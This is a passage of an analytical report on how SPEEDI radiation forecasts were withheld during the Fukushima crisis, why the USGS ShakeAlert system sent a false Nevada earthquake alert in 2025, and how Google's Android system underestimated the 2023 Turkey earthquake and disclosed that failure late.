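*U.S. forces given SPEEDI data early* (Kyodo, AP, 2012) reports that a ministry official confirmed the transfer of SPEEDI data to US forces, which went through the Foreign Ministry. Emails in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2011) show that the US Embassy in Tokyo was passing on SPEEDI maps by 15 March.

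The ministers deciding the evacuation zones apparently had less information. *NISA left prime minister in the dark as Fukushima crisis developed* reports that early on 12 March SPEEDI produced a forecast using an analysis of reactor 1, but neither reached the prime minister's office. A NISA official later said it was unknown why the agency had not sent the analysis. Fukushima Prefecture did receive forecasts, but Mainichi (2012) reported that it deleted five days of them almost entirely unread.

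On 15 March, the day Namie's evacuees left for Nihonmatsu, the science ministry used a forecast to send a monitoring team northwest, where the plume was heading. That evening the team measured 330 microsieverts per hour inside Namie's boundaries. At that rate a person outdoors would reach the normal yearly limit for the public, 1,000 microsieverts, in about three hours.

The number of these evacuees who met the plume on the road is less certain than many accounts suggest. ICANPS wrote in its interim report that their route had followed exactly the direction in which the material spread. In its final report, it said only that people from Namie and neighboring Minamisoma who set out after about 3 p.m. might have traveled with the plume.

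### Two inquiries, two explanations

The cabinet created ICANPS in May 2011, so the executive was in effect examining itself through outsiders. ICANPS interviewed 772 people, according to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), but had no legal power to compel them. Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a special law to create its own commission, NAIIC (2012), the first of its kind in the country's constitutional history. NAIIC could demand documents and ask the Diet to use its own powers to obtain evidence. In Tanaka's *What kind of panel was the NAIIC*, one member explains that the commission reported to the presidents of both houses.

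ICANPS had weaker powers than the other inquiry but reached a harsher verdict on SPEEDI. It concluded that none of the responsible bodies had thought of using the forecasts for evacuation. Officials believed that SPEEDI was useless without plant data. The manual gave the job of informing the public to a response center near the plant or to NISA, but the earthquake and then the radiation had disabled the center, and NISA did not step in. The science ministry did not regard publication as its job. ICANPS found no sign that any of the ministry's SPEEDI staff were on the floor of the prime minister's office where ministers drew the evacuation zones.

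NAIIC thought officials were right not to use the forecasts. According to the Science Council of Japan's summary, NAIIC reasoned that SPEEDI was not accurate enough without release data to define an evacuation zone, and that the accident moved too fast.

An internal science ministry memo dated 19 March 2011 suggests that officials deliberately withheld SPEEDI's predictions. It records that the minister and senior officials had decided on 15 March not to publish them, including one that assumed the reactors would release everything in their cores. The Japan Times (2012) quoted the memo's statement that the predictions "could by no means be released to the public". A ministry official called the memo inaccurate and denied that any such decision had been made. Kan Suzuki, the vice minister at the time, denied that anyone had assumed a total release, but added that publishing such an estimate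 could have caused panic.

If the memo is accurate, ICANPS's explanation covers only the first four days. People who decide that a forecast must not come out have already thought of publishing it, so they would have been concealing the forecasts after 15 March. The transfer to US forces makes the memo somewhat more believable, since it shows that the ministry had already judged the data worth sharing.

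Who was responsible higher up remains disputed. The New York Times' *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* reports that Seiki Soramoto, a lawmaker who had advised the prime minister, blamed the prime minister's office. Goshi Hosono, one of the prime minister's closest aides during the crisis, replied that he first saw the data on 23 March and that the government published them that day.

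There is firmer evidence that officials played down the damage to the reactors. After a NISA official said on 12 March that a core might be melting, the prime minister's office asked to see announcements in advance. Two days later a NISA employee told a press conference that the situation had not reached a meltdown. ICANPS called such remarks extremely inappropriate, whatever the employee believed, because residents and emergency staff had relied on them.

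### Would publication have helped?

The case for publishing the forecasts is strongest for 15 March. That morning, instruments near the plant's main gate recorded around 10,000 microsieverts per hour, so officials knew a large release was under way even though they could not measure it. The forecasts showed them where it was going. In its *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, ICANPS argued that people 20 to 30 km away should have stayed indoors until about 7 a.m. the next day, when the plume was predicted to swing back out to sea, and left then if they had to.

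The venting of reactor 1 three days earlier is nearly as good an example. TEPCO released that gas on purpose, so its timing was roughly known. NISA had the forecast before the pressure dropped, and it pointed toward Kamihatori, a district 5.6 km from the plant. Radiation there reached 1,590 microsieverts per hour at 3 p.m. Warning people there to stay indoors would not have required knowing *Q*.

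Chino later compared the forecasts with readings from the prefecture's monitoring posts. On 12, 15 and 16 March the predicted plumes followed the real ones with a lag of up to about three hours. The forecasts were poor for the near-calm mornings of 12 and 13 March, when the material drifted in several directions. Chino's agency had an interest in the result, but the prefecture took the readings.

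The skeptics still have a good argument, about timing more than accuracy. On the morning of 15 March the plume blew south-southwest. By the afternoon it had turned northwest, and during the night it swung back. A family that saw the 8 a.m. map and fled north could have met the plume a few hours later. Until 16 March the hourly maps also reached only two hours ahead and covered a square 25 km across, so they stopped well short of Nihonmatsu. An afternoon map could not have shown that the wind would turn at dawn. The 24-hour forecasts reached further ahead, but the useful advice would still have been to stay inside and wait for the next update, and that works only if someone keeps issuing updates.

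ICANPS conceded that better use of SPEEDI would probably not have changed the evacuation zones, but it criticized the evacuation orders for not specifying when people should leave or in which direction. On that narrower point, ICANPS is more convincing than NAIIC, because a forecast too rough to set a zone boundary can still be good enough for officials to warn people against driving northwest that night.

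### What Japan decided afterwards

Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, was more skeptical of SPEEDI than NAIIC had been. In October 2014 it decided not to use SPEEDI's calculations in evacuation decisions, because nobody could know the timing and size of a release or remove the uncertainty from weather forecasts. In March 2016 it added that telling people which way a plume would go could confuse the evacuation and increase their exposure. Under its rules, in a full emergency, residents within about 5 km of the plant leave at once and those out to about 30 km stay indoors. After that, officials decide who moves based on measured radiation.

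The governors of Japan's prefectures objected. In 2017 the government replied that local authorities could use forecasts on their own judgment and responsibility. But it had already removed the SPEEDI terminals from the prefectures that host nuclear plants. The Science Council of Japan called this an "abnormal situation" in which the regulator was failing in its duty to local governments.

The council mainly objects that a monitoring post detects a plume only after it arrives, when people may already be breathing it in. Posts also fail in the disasters that damage reactors. In 2011, only one of the 23 posts within 10 km of Fukushima Daiichi kept reporting, and staff had to restart it by hand. The network now has three separate communication links, though an earthquake could still cut two of them.

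Forecasting has also improved. The Science Council of Japan reports that in later reconstructions of the accident, about a dozen models got the plume's direction right to within roughly one of the 16 compass points and its arrival to within two or three hours. When forecasters predicted no plume for a three-hour period, one arrived no more than 0.5% of the time, though this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because there was no plume at most places and times.

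Japanese agencies still use the method, although the regulator bars its use in evacuation decisions. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency runs calculations every day that assume a token release and stores the results, according to its *Atmospheric Dispersion Database System*. Once someone enters the actual release for each time interval, the system scales the stored results to match and adds them up. The regulator's own researchers use detailed dispersion simulations to study when people should evacuate or shelter (Niisoe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026, *Research on the Revision of Emergency Action Levels (EAL)*).

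### Panic, and people who die in evacuations

Suzuki's fear of panic is the usual reason for keeping a frightening forecast secret, but disaster research gives that fear little support. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed some fifty years of studies and found that people in disasters rarely lose control. They look for their families and often help strangers. Disorder does happen, as when drivers in Ocean Shores went the wrong way after Washington's false tsunami alarm, but mass panic is uncommon.

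A better reason for caution is that calm people may leave when they would be safer at home. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the area within 15 miles, according to Zeigler, Brunn and Johnson (1981) in *Evacuation from a Nuclear Technological Disaster*. But secrecy does not prevent such departures. Many residents 20 to 30 km from Fukushima Daiichi left despite the order to stay indoors, without a forecast showing which road to avoid.

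Evacuation can be more deadly than radiation for old and sick people. In *Loss of Life after Evacuation*, Tanigawa and colleagues (2012) reported that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and care homes near the plant, from causes such as cold, dehydration and untreated illness. In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied five homes in Minamisoma and found that the death rate after the evacuation rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the indirect effects of the whole disaster, many of them among elderly evacuees. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation exposure.

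In the cost-loss rule, these deaths are part of *C*, the cost of warning, which is therefore much larger for a care home than for a healthy family with a car. They are a strong reason against publishing an alarming map without advice, since some managers would have responded by moving frail residents.

The evacuation deaths count less heavily against publishing the forecasts, because officials ordered the evacuations without using them. At Futaba Hospital, soldiers spent more than five hours driving bedridden patients to a high school gymnasium. Hospitals had agreed to take some of the patients, but the soldiers had no radio to receive the news. Local officials then left Futaba Hospital just before the next rescue team arrived, and that team missed the patients in an annex. Nomura and colleagues found large differences in mortality between care homes, which suggests that how staff moved people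 mattered a great deal. On 15 March the forecasts supported keeping people indoors, which would also have suited frail patients if staff, food and medicine could reach the building.

A temporary delay in publishing the prediction of a total release is easier to defend than a delay in publishing an hourly map of where the wind is blowing. The prediction described something that might never happen, and it gave most people no useful instruction. ICANPS took a similar view of another worst-case study, which the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission wrote for the prime minister later in March. It declined to condemn the government for keeping the study private, but thought that officials could have published it with a full explanation of its assumptions.

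### What a log could prove

Most of the timeline above is known because the forecasts had time stamps. A complete log would record when each run finished, what release the staff assumed, what the map showed and which offices received it. That is enough to refute a claim that no forecast existed, or that NISA had none before the venting. If the sender keeps the log, it also survives if a recipient deletes the files, as Fukushima Prefecture did. Copies abroad, such as the American embassy's emails, are a further check.

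Such a log would be weaker evidence of what people knew. It could show that nobody sent Hosono a forecast before 23 March, but someone could still have told him about one. Between 17 and 20 March, American aircraft measured the contamination northwest of the plant, and the Foreign Ministry passed the maps to NISA. ICANPS could not establish whether the agency's executives ever saw them, partly because the people involved no longer remembered clearly.

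The log would be even less useful for establishing motive. Chino could not find out why the forecast for the explosion of reactor 1 assumed a release starting at 5 p.m., when the building had exploded at 3:36. The log would look the same whether officials had thought the maps worthless, assumed that another office would publish them, or feared the public's reaction. The only document about the choice not to publish them is the memo of 19 March, and the ministry disputes its accuracy.

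About three months after the accident, the broadcaster NHK found that the ministry and NISA had left some early forecasts out of a release they had promised would be complete, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Japanese federal agencies none too "SPEEDI" at admitting truth about meltdowns*. SPEEDI ran its standard forecast every hour, so an outsider could notice a missing one by counting. But officials also ordered special forecasts that followed no schedule, and an outsider could not tell if one of these was missing unless the system numbered every run.

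## The false earthquake alert in Nevada, 2025

Japanese officials had days to decide whether to publish SPEEDI's forecasts, but an earthquake warning is useful for only seconds, so it goes out without a person's approval. On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, warned people as far away as San Francisco of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened.

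### How a warning can outrun an earthquake

An earthquake sends out two kinds of waves. The P-waves travel through rock at about 3.7 miles (6 km) per second and rarely do damage. The slower S-waves cause most of the strong shaking. Sensors close to the source can detect the P-waves early enough for a computer to warn people further away before the S-waves arrive, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains.

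*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system issues an alert. About 1,400 seismic stations send data to four processing centers. Once at least four stations have picked up P-waves, a program called EPIC estimates where the earthquake began and how large it is. Another program predicts how hard the ground will shake at each distance, and a third issues a message if the magnitude and the predicted shaking are above set limits. Where stations are dense, the first message goes out 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake starts. Apps and phone networks then deliver it, some in under a second and others much more slowly.

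A short calculation shows why no person can approve the message. Let *d* be someone's distance from the epicenter in kilometers. S-waves travel at about 3.5 km per second, the speed that fits the arrival times in USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), the automatic record of the Nevada alert. Then, in seconds,

*warning time = d / 3.5 − (detection + approval + delivery)*.

If detection takes 5 seconds, delivery takes 2 and no one has to approve the alert, someone 30 km from the epicenter gets less than 2 seconds of warning, someone 60 km away gets 10, and someone 100 km away gets about 22. People need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. If a duty officer spends 20 seconds looking at the data, nobody within about 95 km gets any warning. According to McGuire and colleagues, warnings of onshore earthquakes most help people roughly 30 to 100 km from the epicenter, so even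 a very quick human check would use up nearly all of their time. In Hawaii, sending an alert from a template took two minutes.

The argument is weaker for distant places. San Francisco is about 180 miles from the supposed epicenter in Nevada, and S-waves would have taken more than 80 seconds to reach it. A person could have checked the data in that time, but a real earthquake of that size would hardly have shaken the city.

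### Five stations and no earthquake

ShakeAlert issued its first message at 8:07:09 a.m., predicting moderate shaking in Carson City and light shaking in Reno. The warning went out as a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) and through MyShake, an app developed by the University of California, Berkeley. At least one television station reported the earthquake as real, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*.

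USGS has staff on watch around the clock, but they check an alert only after it has gone out. Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, said in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that they looked at the data, saw that the alert was false and had it taken off the web pages. USGS announced the cancellation on X at 8:45, according to SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada Appears to Have Been Fake* (2025). That was 38 minutes after the first message, which USGS's own record puts at 8:07, although the post gave the time of the alert as 8:06.

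USGS published its explanation on 13 January in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The software had interpreted data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border as one earthquake. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centers were malfunctioning. The fourth was broken. The fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter. USGS wrote that the software had safeguards against such signals, but that they "proved insufficient in this case".

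Requiring four stations protects against false alerts only if the stations fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading in any given minute. Four independent stations would all fail together about once in two million years. If three of them depend on a shared link that fails one minute in 1,000, all four would fail together about once every two years. In December, three of the five readings had a common cause, so one more bad reading was enough to reach the minimum of four.

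The common cause may have been a single station. In *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025), Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said that a faulty power system there had played a part. Angie Lux, a Berkeley scientist who works on ShakeAlert, said that the station had caused the transmission problems and that the software should have discarded the bad data. USGS did not mention the power system in January.

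In 1979, NORAD's officers could compare satellite data with radar data. ShakeAlert also has a second kind of sensor, about 950 satellite-positioning stations that measure how far the ground has moved and send their data by a largely separate route. But the software uses these stations only to help estimate the size of very large earthquakes. The seismic estimate must be at least magnitude 6.0 and the stations' own estimate at least 7.0, so they could not have contradicted a false 5.9. Their data are also noisy and might not have ruled out an earthquake of that size even if the software had used them.

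Another safeguard, the Alert Pause, addresses early magnitude estimates, which tend to be too high. For the first 5 seconds, the software sends no alert further than 100 km from the epicenter. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4. Five seconds later it was 5.5, and the pause had prevented an unnecessary WEA in Sacramento. The pause works if new data correct the first estimate, but on 4 December the estimate stayed at 5.9 throughout.

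A design choice also helped the false alert reach California. Version 3 of the software, in use since March 2024, allows alerts for an epicenter outside the three states if the predicted shaking extends into them. The rule is sensible because an earthquake outside the three states can still shake places inside them, but it makes Californians more dependent on stations at the edge of the network.

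### USGS investigates itself

USGS runs ShakeAlert and also investigated the failure. On 10 December, five members of Congress from California sent the USGS director four questions (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking, and what safeguards USGS had in place or was considering adding. They also asked how USGS was working with state and local officials on the effects of the alert, and what criteria decide whether the public gets an alert.

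The January account, published 40 days after the alert, largely answers the question about the stations but does not explain why the communications failed. Its only information about safeguards is that they exist, that they were not enough, and that USGS was working on changes to how the software handles false triggers. It contains nothing about state and local officials. The alert criteria were already public. It is unclear whether the five members got a separate reply.

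USGS called its analysis preliminary. Nearly eleven months later, there is no sign of a final technical report or a description of its software changes. The only recorded step is that some Nevada stations were temporarily disconnected from ShakeAlert during the investigation. San Francisco Download's *False Earthquake Alerts Hit Northern California Again in 2026* (2026) reports that USGS's automated system falsely detected several earthquakes one night that April, without sending loud warnings to phones. The site is a weak source, and even if the report is right, the cause may have differed from that of the Nevada alert.

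The missing detail also matters politically. Governor Gavin Newsom of California linked the false alert to the Trump administration's cuts at federal agencies. The Interior Department, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause was "purely technical". Both could be right, because a power supply can fail through bad luck or skipped maintenance, and only maintenance records would show which. KFI AM 640's *California Earthquake Alert System Faces Funding Cuts* (2026) reports a proposed cut of $25.2 million for 2027, which Congress has not yet decided on.

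ShakeAlert's scientists have done a fuller review before. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Performance during the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake Sequence* describes how they examined the log files and replayed the data through the system after two large earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019. They found a design failure. The software gave so much weight to EPIC, which uses only the first few seconds of data, that the system's estimate could not have reached the true magnitude of 7.1 even with perfect communications. As a result, USGS and its partners spent years rebuilding the software.

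The ShakeAlert team also uses replay to test new versions of the software. According to *Earthquake Early Warning Testing* (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026), they run recordings of moderate and large earthquakes, and a few synthetic ones, through the proposed software, then run it on live data for at least two weeks. This is a good test of how the software handles earthquakes, but a poor test of how it handles broken equipment. ShakeAlert had sent public alerts for about 320 weeks before its first wholly false one on 4 December, so a two-week trial would have had roughly a 1 in 160 chance of including that day. Adding that day's data to the recordings would improve the test, and USGS may have done so.

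An outsider can do much less. The system's automatic summary of the false alert, produced five minutes after the first message, is public and gives the time, the estimated magnitude and the number of stations used. The code is private under an agreement among its authors, so outsiders cannot rerun it on that day's data. An independent rerun would also need the data exactly as the processing centers received them, because a clean copy from the seismometer might not contain the error if the fault lay in the communications.

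### The record since 2019

Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, counted 95 events that the system rated at magnitude 4.5 or more between October 2019 and September 2023. Of these, 94 were real earthquakes. They classed seven of the 95 as "false" because the official catalog had no earthquake within 100 km and 30 seconds of the system's estimate, though six of the seven were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. They labeled three other detections "missed" because the estimated location was so far off. The system produced nothing for four earthquakes at the edges of its area.

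For the same period, the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) reports 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes, of which seven were mislocated and five underestimated. The two counts presumably differ because one covers everything the software detected and the other covers public warnings. An auditor would have to settle what each count includes before comparing years, since a mislocated earthquake can count as a detection, a false alert or a miss.

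One of the 95 events did not correspond to a real earthquake. That is hard to reconcile with Lux's statement to the *New York Times* that the December 2025 alert was the first the system had sent by mistake. Robert de Groot of USGS was more careful, telling KQED that the December alert was the first "through and through false alert delivery". Perhaps no phone received an alert for the earlier false event.

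By December 2025 MyShake had delivered more than 170 alerts for real earthquakes, so wholly false alerts are rare, though exaggerated ones are less so. In 2021 phones across Northern California received a warning of a magnitude 6 earthquake near Truckee, close to the Nevada border, that was actually a 4.7, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California*. In 2023 a MyShake drill woke users at 3:19 a.m. because someone had scheduled it for 10:19 a.m. Greenwich time instead of Pacific time.

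Late alerts are the more serious weakness. The Congressional Research Service found that WEA messages often arrived after the shaking had started. In the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, which also set off the tsunami warning described earlier, the first estimate took 15 seconds because the epicenter was offshore. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, report that phones received about five million alerts and that the longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds. They also found that a spurious signal from one station happened to keep the estimated location accurate, and they named the handling of such signals as a problem to fix. The same problem caused the false alert a year after the earthquake.

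### Why so many people get alerts they don't need

On 24 June 2026 a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County caused damage and injuries near the epicenter. Well over a million people got alerts, according to de Groot, and many in Oakland and Berkeley felt nothing. *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) reports that some alerts reached Reno, more than 180 miles away, because the first magnitude estimate was too high.

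Most of this was deliberate, because each delivery channel has two thresholds, a minimum magnitude for the earthquake and a minimum shaking intensity at the phone's location. Intensity is measured on the Modified Mercalli scale, where III is weak, IV light, V moderate and VI strong. The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* gives the current thresholds for MyShake and WEA, and McGuire and colleagues give those for Android phones.

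| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum predicted shaking |
|---|---|---|
| MyShake app | 4.5 | III (weak) |
| Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) | 5.0 | IV (light) |
| Android, silent notice | 4.5 | III (weak) |
| Android, loud alert | 4.5 | V (moderate) |

A large earthquake looks smaller at first, while the fault is still breaking, so the system warns people even of shaking they may not notice. The area of predicted light shaking reaches 100 km from the epicenter once the estimated magnitude hits 5.6, often in the first message. The area of predicted moderate shaking reaches that far only at about magnitude 6.7, typically 5 to 10 seconds later. When McGuire and colleagues replayed the magnitude 7.1 earthquake of 2016 in Kumamoto, Japan, the light-shaking threshold gave some strongly shaken places 20 to 40 seconds of warning. The moderate-shaking threshold gave 15 to 20 seconds at best.

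Light shaking from a magnitude 7 earthquake extends about 300 km, so a low threshold means alerting people across that area, most of whom are in no danger. Under the cost-loss rule, a low threshold is easier to defend here than for tsunami sirens, because getting under a table for a minute is far less disruptive than evacuating a coast. Rowe told Palma she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. She is not a neutral judge, since her laboratory supplies data to ShakeAlert and is working to extend it to Nevada, but this comparison supports her view. McGuire and colleagues wrote that researchers do not yet understand well whether people begin to ignore earthquake alerts.

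They suggested that channels wanting fewer alerts could raise the minimum magnitude to about 5.5, since the first estimate in a large earthquake is usually higher than that. But the first estimate for the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino was only 5.6, and a slightly lower one would have delayed the alert with that minimum. The change also would not have prevented the June alert in Oakland, because that earthquake's actual magnitude was 5.6.

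### Rules written by hand

The false alert probably wasn't a failure of AI in the sense most people now use the term, although the AI Incident Database lists it as one in *Incident 1303*. McGuire and colleagues describe version 3 as a set of formulas, weighted averages and fixed limits, with no machine learning. Researchers have tested learned components, and *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* concerns a trial in EPIC itself. An earlier proposal, *An EPIC Machine Learning Implementation*, aimed to cut false triggers drastically, which its developers hoped would let them issue alerts based on fewer than four stations. It is unclear whether any such component now runs in the live system.

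Whether the system used hand-written rules or a learned classifier made no difference to the people who took cover on 4 December, because in either case no human would have seen the message before it went out. The method does matter to an investigator. With hand-written rules, an engineer can replay the data, find the rule that let the bad readings through and change it. A learned classifier would also give the same answer on replay, but it would be harder to find out why it had classified a broken link as an earthquake, or to be sure that retraining had fixed the error.

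## Google's missed earthquake warnings in Turkey, 2023

Five minutes after ShakeAlert's false alert in Nevada, anyone could look up the estimated magnitude and the number of stations behind it. Google runs a much larger earthquake warning system, covering nearly 100 countries, but outsiders learn how it performed mainly from the company. On 6 February 2023 the system badly underestimated an earthquake that devastated southern Turkey, and figures on its performance came out more than two years later.

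### Phones as seismometers

Every phone that runs Google's Android operating system contains an accelerometer, the sensor that rotates the picture when the owner turns the phone. The Google engineer Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that a phone lying still can also detect an earthquake's early P-waves. The phone then sends a signal and its rough location to Google's server, which compares reports from many phones to determine whether an earthquake is under way and estimate its location and magnitude.

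The server can then send two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" warns of light shaking and follows the phone's settings. "Take Action" warns of stronger shaking. It fills the screen, sounds a loud alarm and overrides Do Not Disturb, so it is the only one likely to wake anybody at night.

The estimated magnitude determines who gets which alert, because the server uses it to predict how far each level of shaking will reach. Google's exact method is its own, but Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024), in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, give the formula behind a smaller phone-based system, the Earthquake Network app. If *M* is the magnitude and *r* the distance in kilometers from the point underground where the fault starts to break, the predicted intensity *I* on the Mercalli scale is

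*I = 1.03 M − 2.15 log₁₀ r + 2.31*.

Google's loud alert is for intensity V and above. With *I* at 5, a magnitude of 7.8 gives an *r* of about 300 km, and a magnitude of 4.9 gives about 12 km. If the magnitude 4.9 rupture starts 10 km underground, the loud alert covers a circle on the surface only 7 or 8 km in radius.

### 6 February 2023

The first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, struck at 4:17 a.m., when most people were asleep. A second, of magnitude 7.5, followed about nine hours later. Together they killed more than 55,000 people.

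Google's server estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never raised the estimate above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. The system sent 469 Take Action alerts and about half a million Be Aware alerts. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people within 98 miles of the epicenter could have received the loud Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds' notice. About one in 21,000 of those people received it.

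The magnitude estimates for the second earthquake, 6.1 and then 6.3, were better but still far too low. The server sent 8,158 loud alerts and just under four million quiet ones.

Both cases were missed alerts, though it is unclear how many lives the loud alert would have saved. Many people would have had time to take cover, but a table gives little protection when a building collapses, and few people on upper floors could have reached the street in 35 seconds.

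### Why the estimate stayed low

Google's researchers found three causes. The software tracked an earthquake for only 10 seconds, while this fault kept breaking for almost 80. Too many of the phones it relied on gave noisy data. And the quiet alerts made phones vibrate, which disturbed the accelerometers measuring the earthquake. All three look like design failures, since the software did roughly what its makers built it to do.

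Google extended the tracking time to 30 seconds, became more selective about phones and stopped the quiet alert from vibrating. When it simulated the first earthquake again with the changed software, the server sent 10 million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones.

Google's explanation can be judged against how other systems performed. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) tests EPIC on recordings from Turkish seismic stations and compares the results with an earlier test of FinDer. ShakeAlert uses both programs. Another system, Earthquake Network, was running live on the day. Its developers' formula and the 141 km radius of its strongest warning imply a magnitude estimate of about 7.1.

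| System | Estimates for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake |
|---|---|
| Google, live | 4.5 after 7.1 seconds, never above 4.9 |
| Google, simulated with the changed software | 4.6 after 6.3 seconds, 7.4 after 24 seconds |
| Earthquake Network, live | About 7.1 after 12.8 seconds |
| EPIC, simulated | 5.6 after 4.6 seconds, 6.7 after 12.6 seconds |
| FinDer, simulated | 4.4 after 7 seconds, above 6.7 after 18 seconds |

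A low first estimate was therefore normal. FinDer began lower than Google did, and Google's repaired software still begins at 4.6. The failure was that Google's estimate hardly grew. The 10-second limit probably explains only part of this, because EPIC and Earthquake Network both came much closer to the true magnitude within 13 seconds. The noisy and vibrating phones may have mattered more.

### The smaller app

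Earthquake Network had only 53 phones monitoring within 100 km of the epicenter, and it based its warning on 20 of them. The system takes each phone's peak acceleration over three seconds, finds the median and converts it directly into a magnitude, without waiting for the fault to finish breaking. According to Finazzi and colleagues, users in the worst-hit places had up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking.

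The app warned 62,419 people of mild shaking, some of them up to 3,500 km away, and many presumably felt nothing. In Antakya, where the shaking was among the most violent, it told users to expect only moderate shaking, though they had about a minute to react. Only 382 people received the strongest warning, because the app had about 33,000 users in Turkey. Within hours, the number of Turkish users jumped to 225,000, the servers overloaded, and the app missed the second earthquake.

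Finazzi and colleagues published both the success and the failure about a year after the earthquakes. Their analysis was not independent, since the company behind the app supplied the data under a research agreement with Finazzi. But they reported the number of phones, the timing of the alert and the formulas, so readers can check much of the reasoning.

The paper by Finazzi and colleagues also contains an error that Google could have prevented. They wrote that their app was "apparently the only one operating during this earthquake," but Google's system had also been running and had sent half a million alerts. The public evidence they had about Google's system was a BBC investigation that had found nobody who received its warning.

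### What Google disclosed, and when

The BBC began its investigation hoping to show how well the technology worked. Its reporters visited Adana, Iskenderun and Osmaniye and spoke to hundreds of people, according to bne IntelliNews. They found a few people who had received an alert for the second earthquake, but nobody who had received one before the first.

Google's product lead, Micah Berman, replied, "We are confident that this system fired and sent alerts." Hürriyet Daily News' *Google alert failed to warn people of earthquake* reported at the time that Google also said it had sent its alert to millions of people before the first earthquake. Google later put the number at about half a million. Someone may have confused the two earthquakes, since the second produced nearly four million alerts.

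Google offered weak evidence that its alerts had reached people. It gave the BBC a list of 13 social media posts, but only one concerned the first earthquake, and the person who wrote it was not sure they had received an alert. Android Authority's *Android's earthquake alerts may have failed in Turkey* (2023) reports that Google also cited user surveys but would not share the details. If those surveys resembled the one Google describes in its later work, which is attached to the alerts, they could not have settled the matter, because people who received no alert would never have seen the questions.

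In a written statement in July 2023, Google said that the system had "detected both major earthquakes", which was true, and suggested that people might not have noticed an alert in the middle of the night. The statement did not mention that the software had mistaken a magnitude 7.8 earthquake for a 4.9. The BBC later reported that Google had also told it that the system "performed well", a phrase that does not appear in the written statement.

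Google admitted the failure in July 2025 in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. News reports disagree about whether the paper covers the Turkish failure. 9to5Google's *Google confirms Android Earthquake Alerts partially failed during deadly 2023 quake* reports that neither the paper nor Google's accompanying blog post does. The blog post does leave it out, presenting three successful cases, including a later Turkish earthquake. But the paper appears to cover it, since the BBC quotes its explanation of what went wrong and a later Google study refers readers to it for the system's performance in both 2023 earthquakes. Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) also mentioned the two underestimates on 20 July, eight days before Euronews (2025) and others picked up the BBC's story.

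The mix-up is understandable because the paper's abstract mentions the magnitude 7.8 earthquake only as the largest the system had detected. Someone who read only the abstract would think the system had handled it successfully.

Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC, "I'm really frustrated that it took so long." In July 2023, Google could presumably have reported how many alerts it had sent, since that is a simple count, although a full technical explanation and journal publication take time. USGS was also slow to explain its false Nevada alert, but it did so in 40 days.

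This evidence doesn't show whether Google hid a failure it understood or Berman spoke before anyone had compared the estimates with the real magnitude. Internal messages from the spring and summer of 2023 could show which happened, but no outsider is known to have seen them.

### Whether the repair worked

Google's simulation is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers had changed the software after studying that earthquake. The software's performance in new earthquakes is a better test.

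On 23 April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), nearly all of them at Google, report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds, estimated its magnitude at 6.04 and alerted more than 16 million users. They calculate that 90% of the people in the area of at least weak shaking could have received a correct alert in time.

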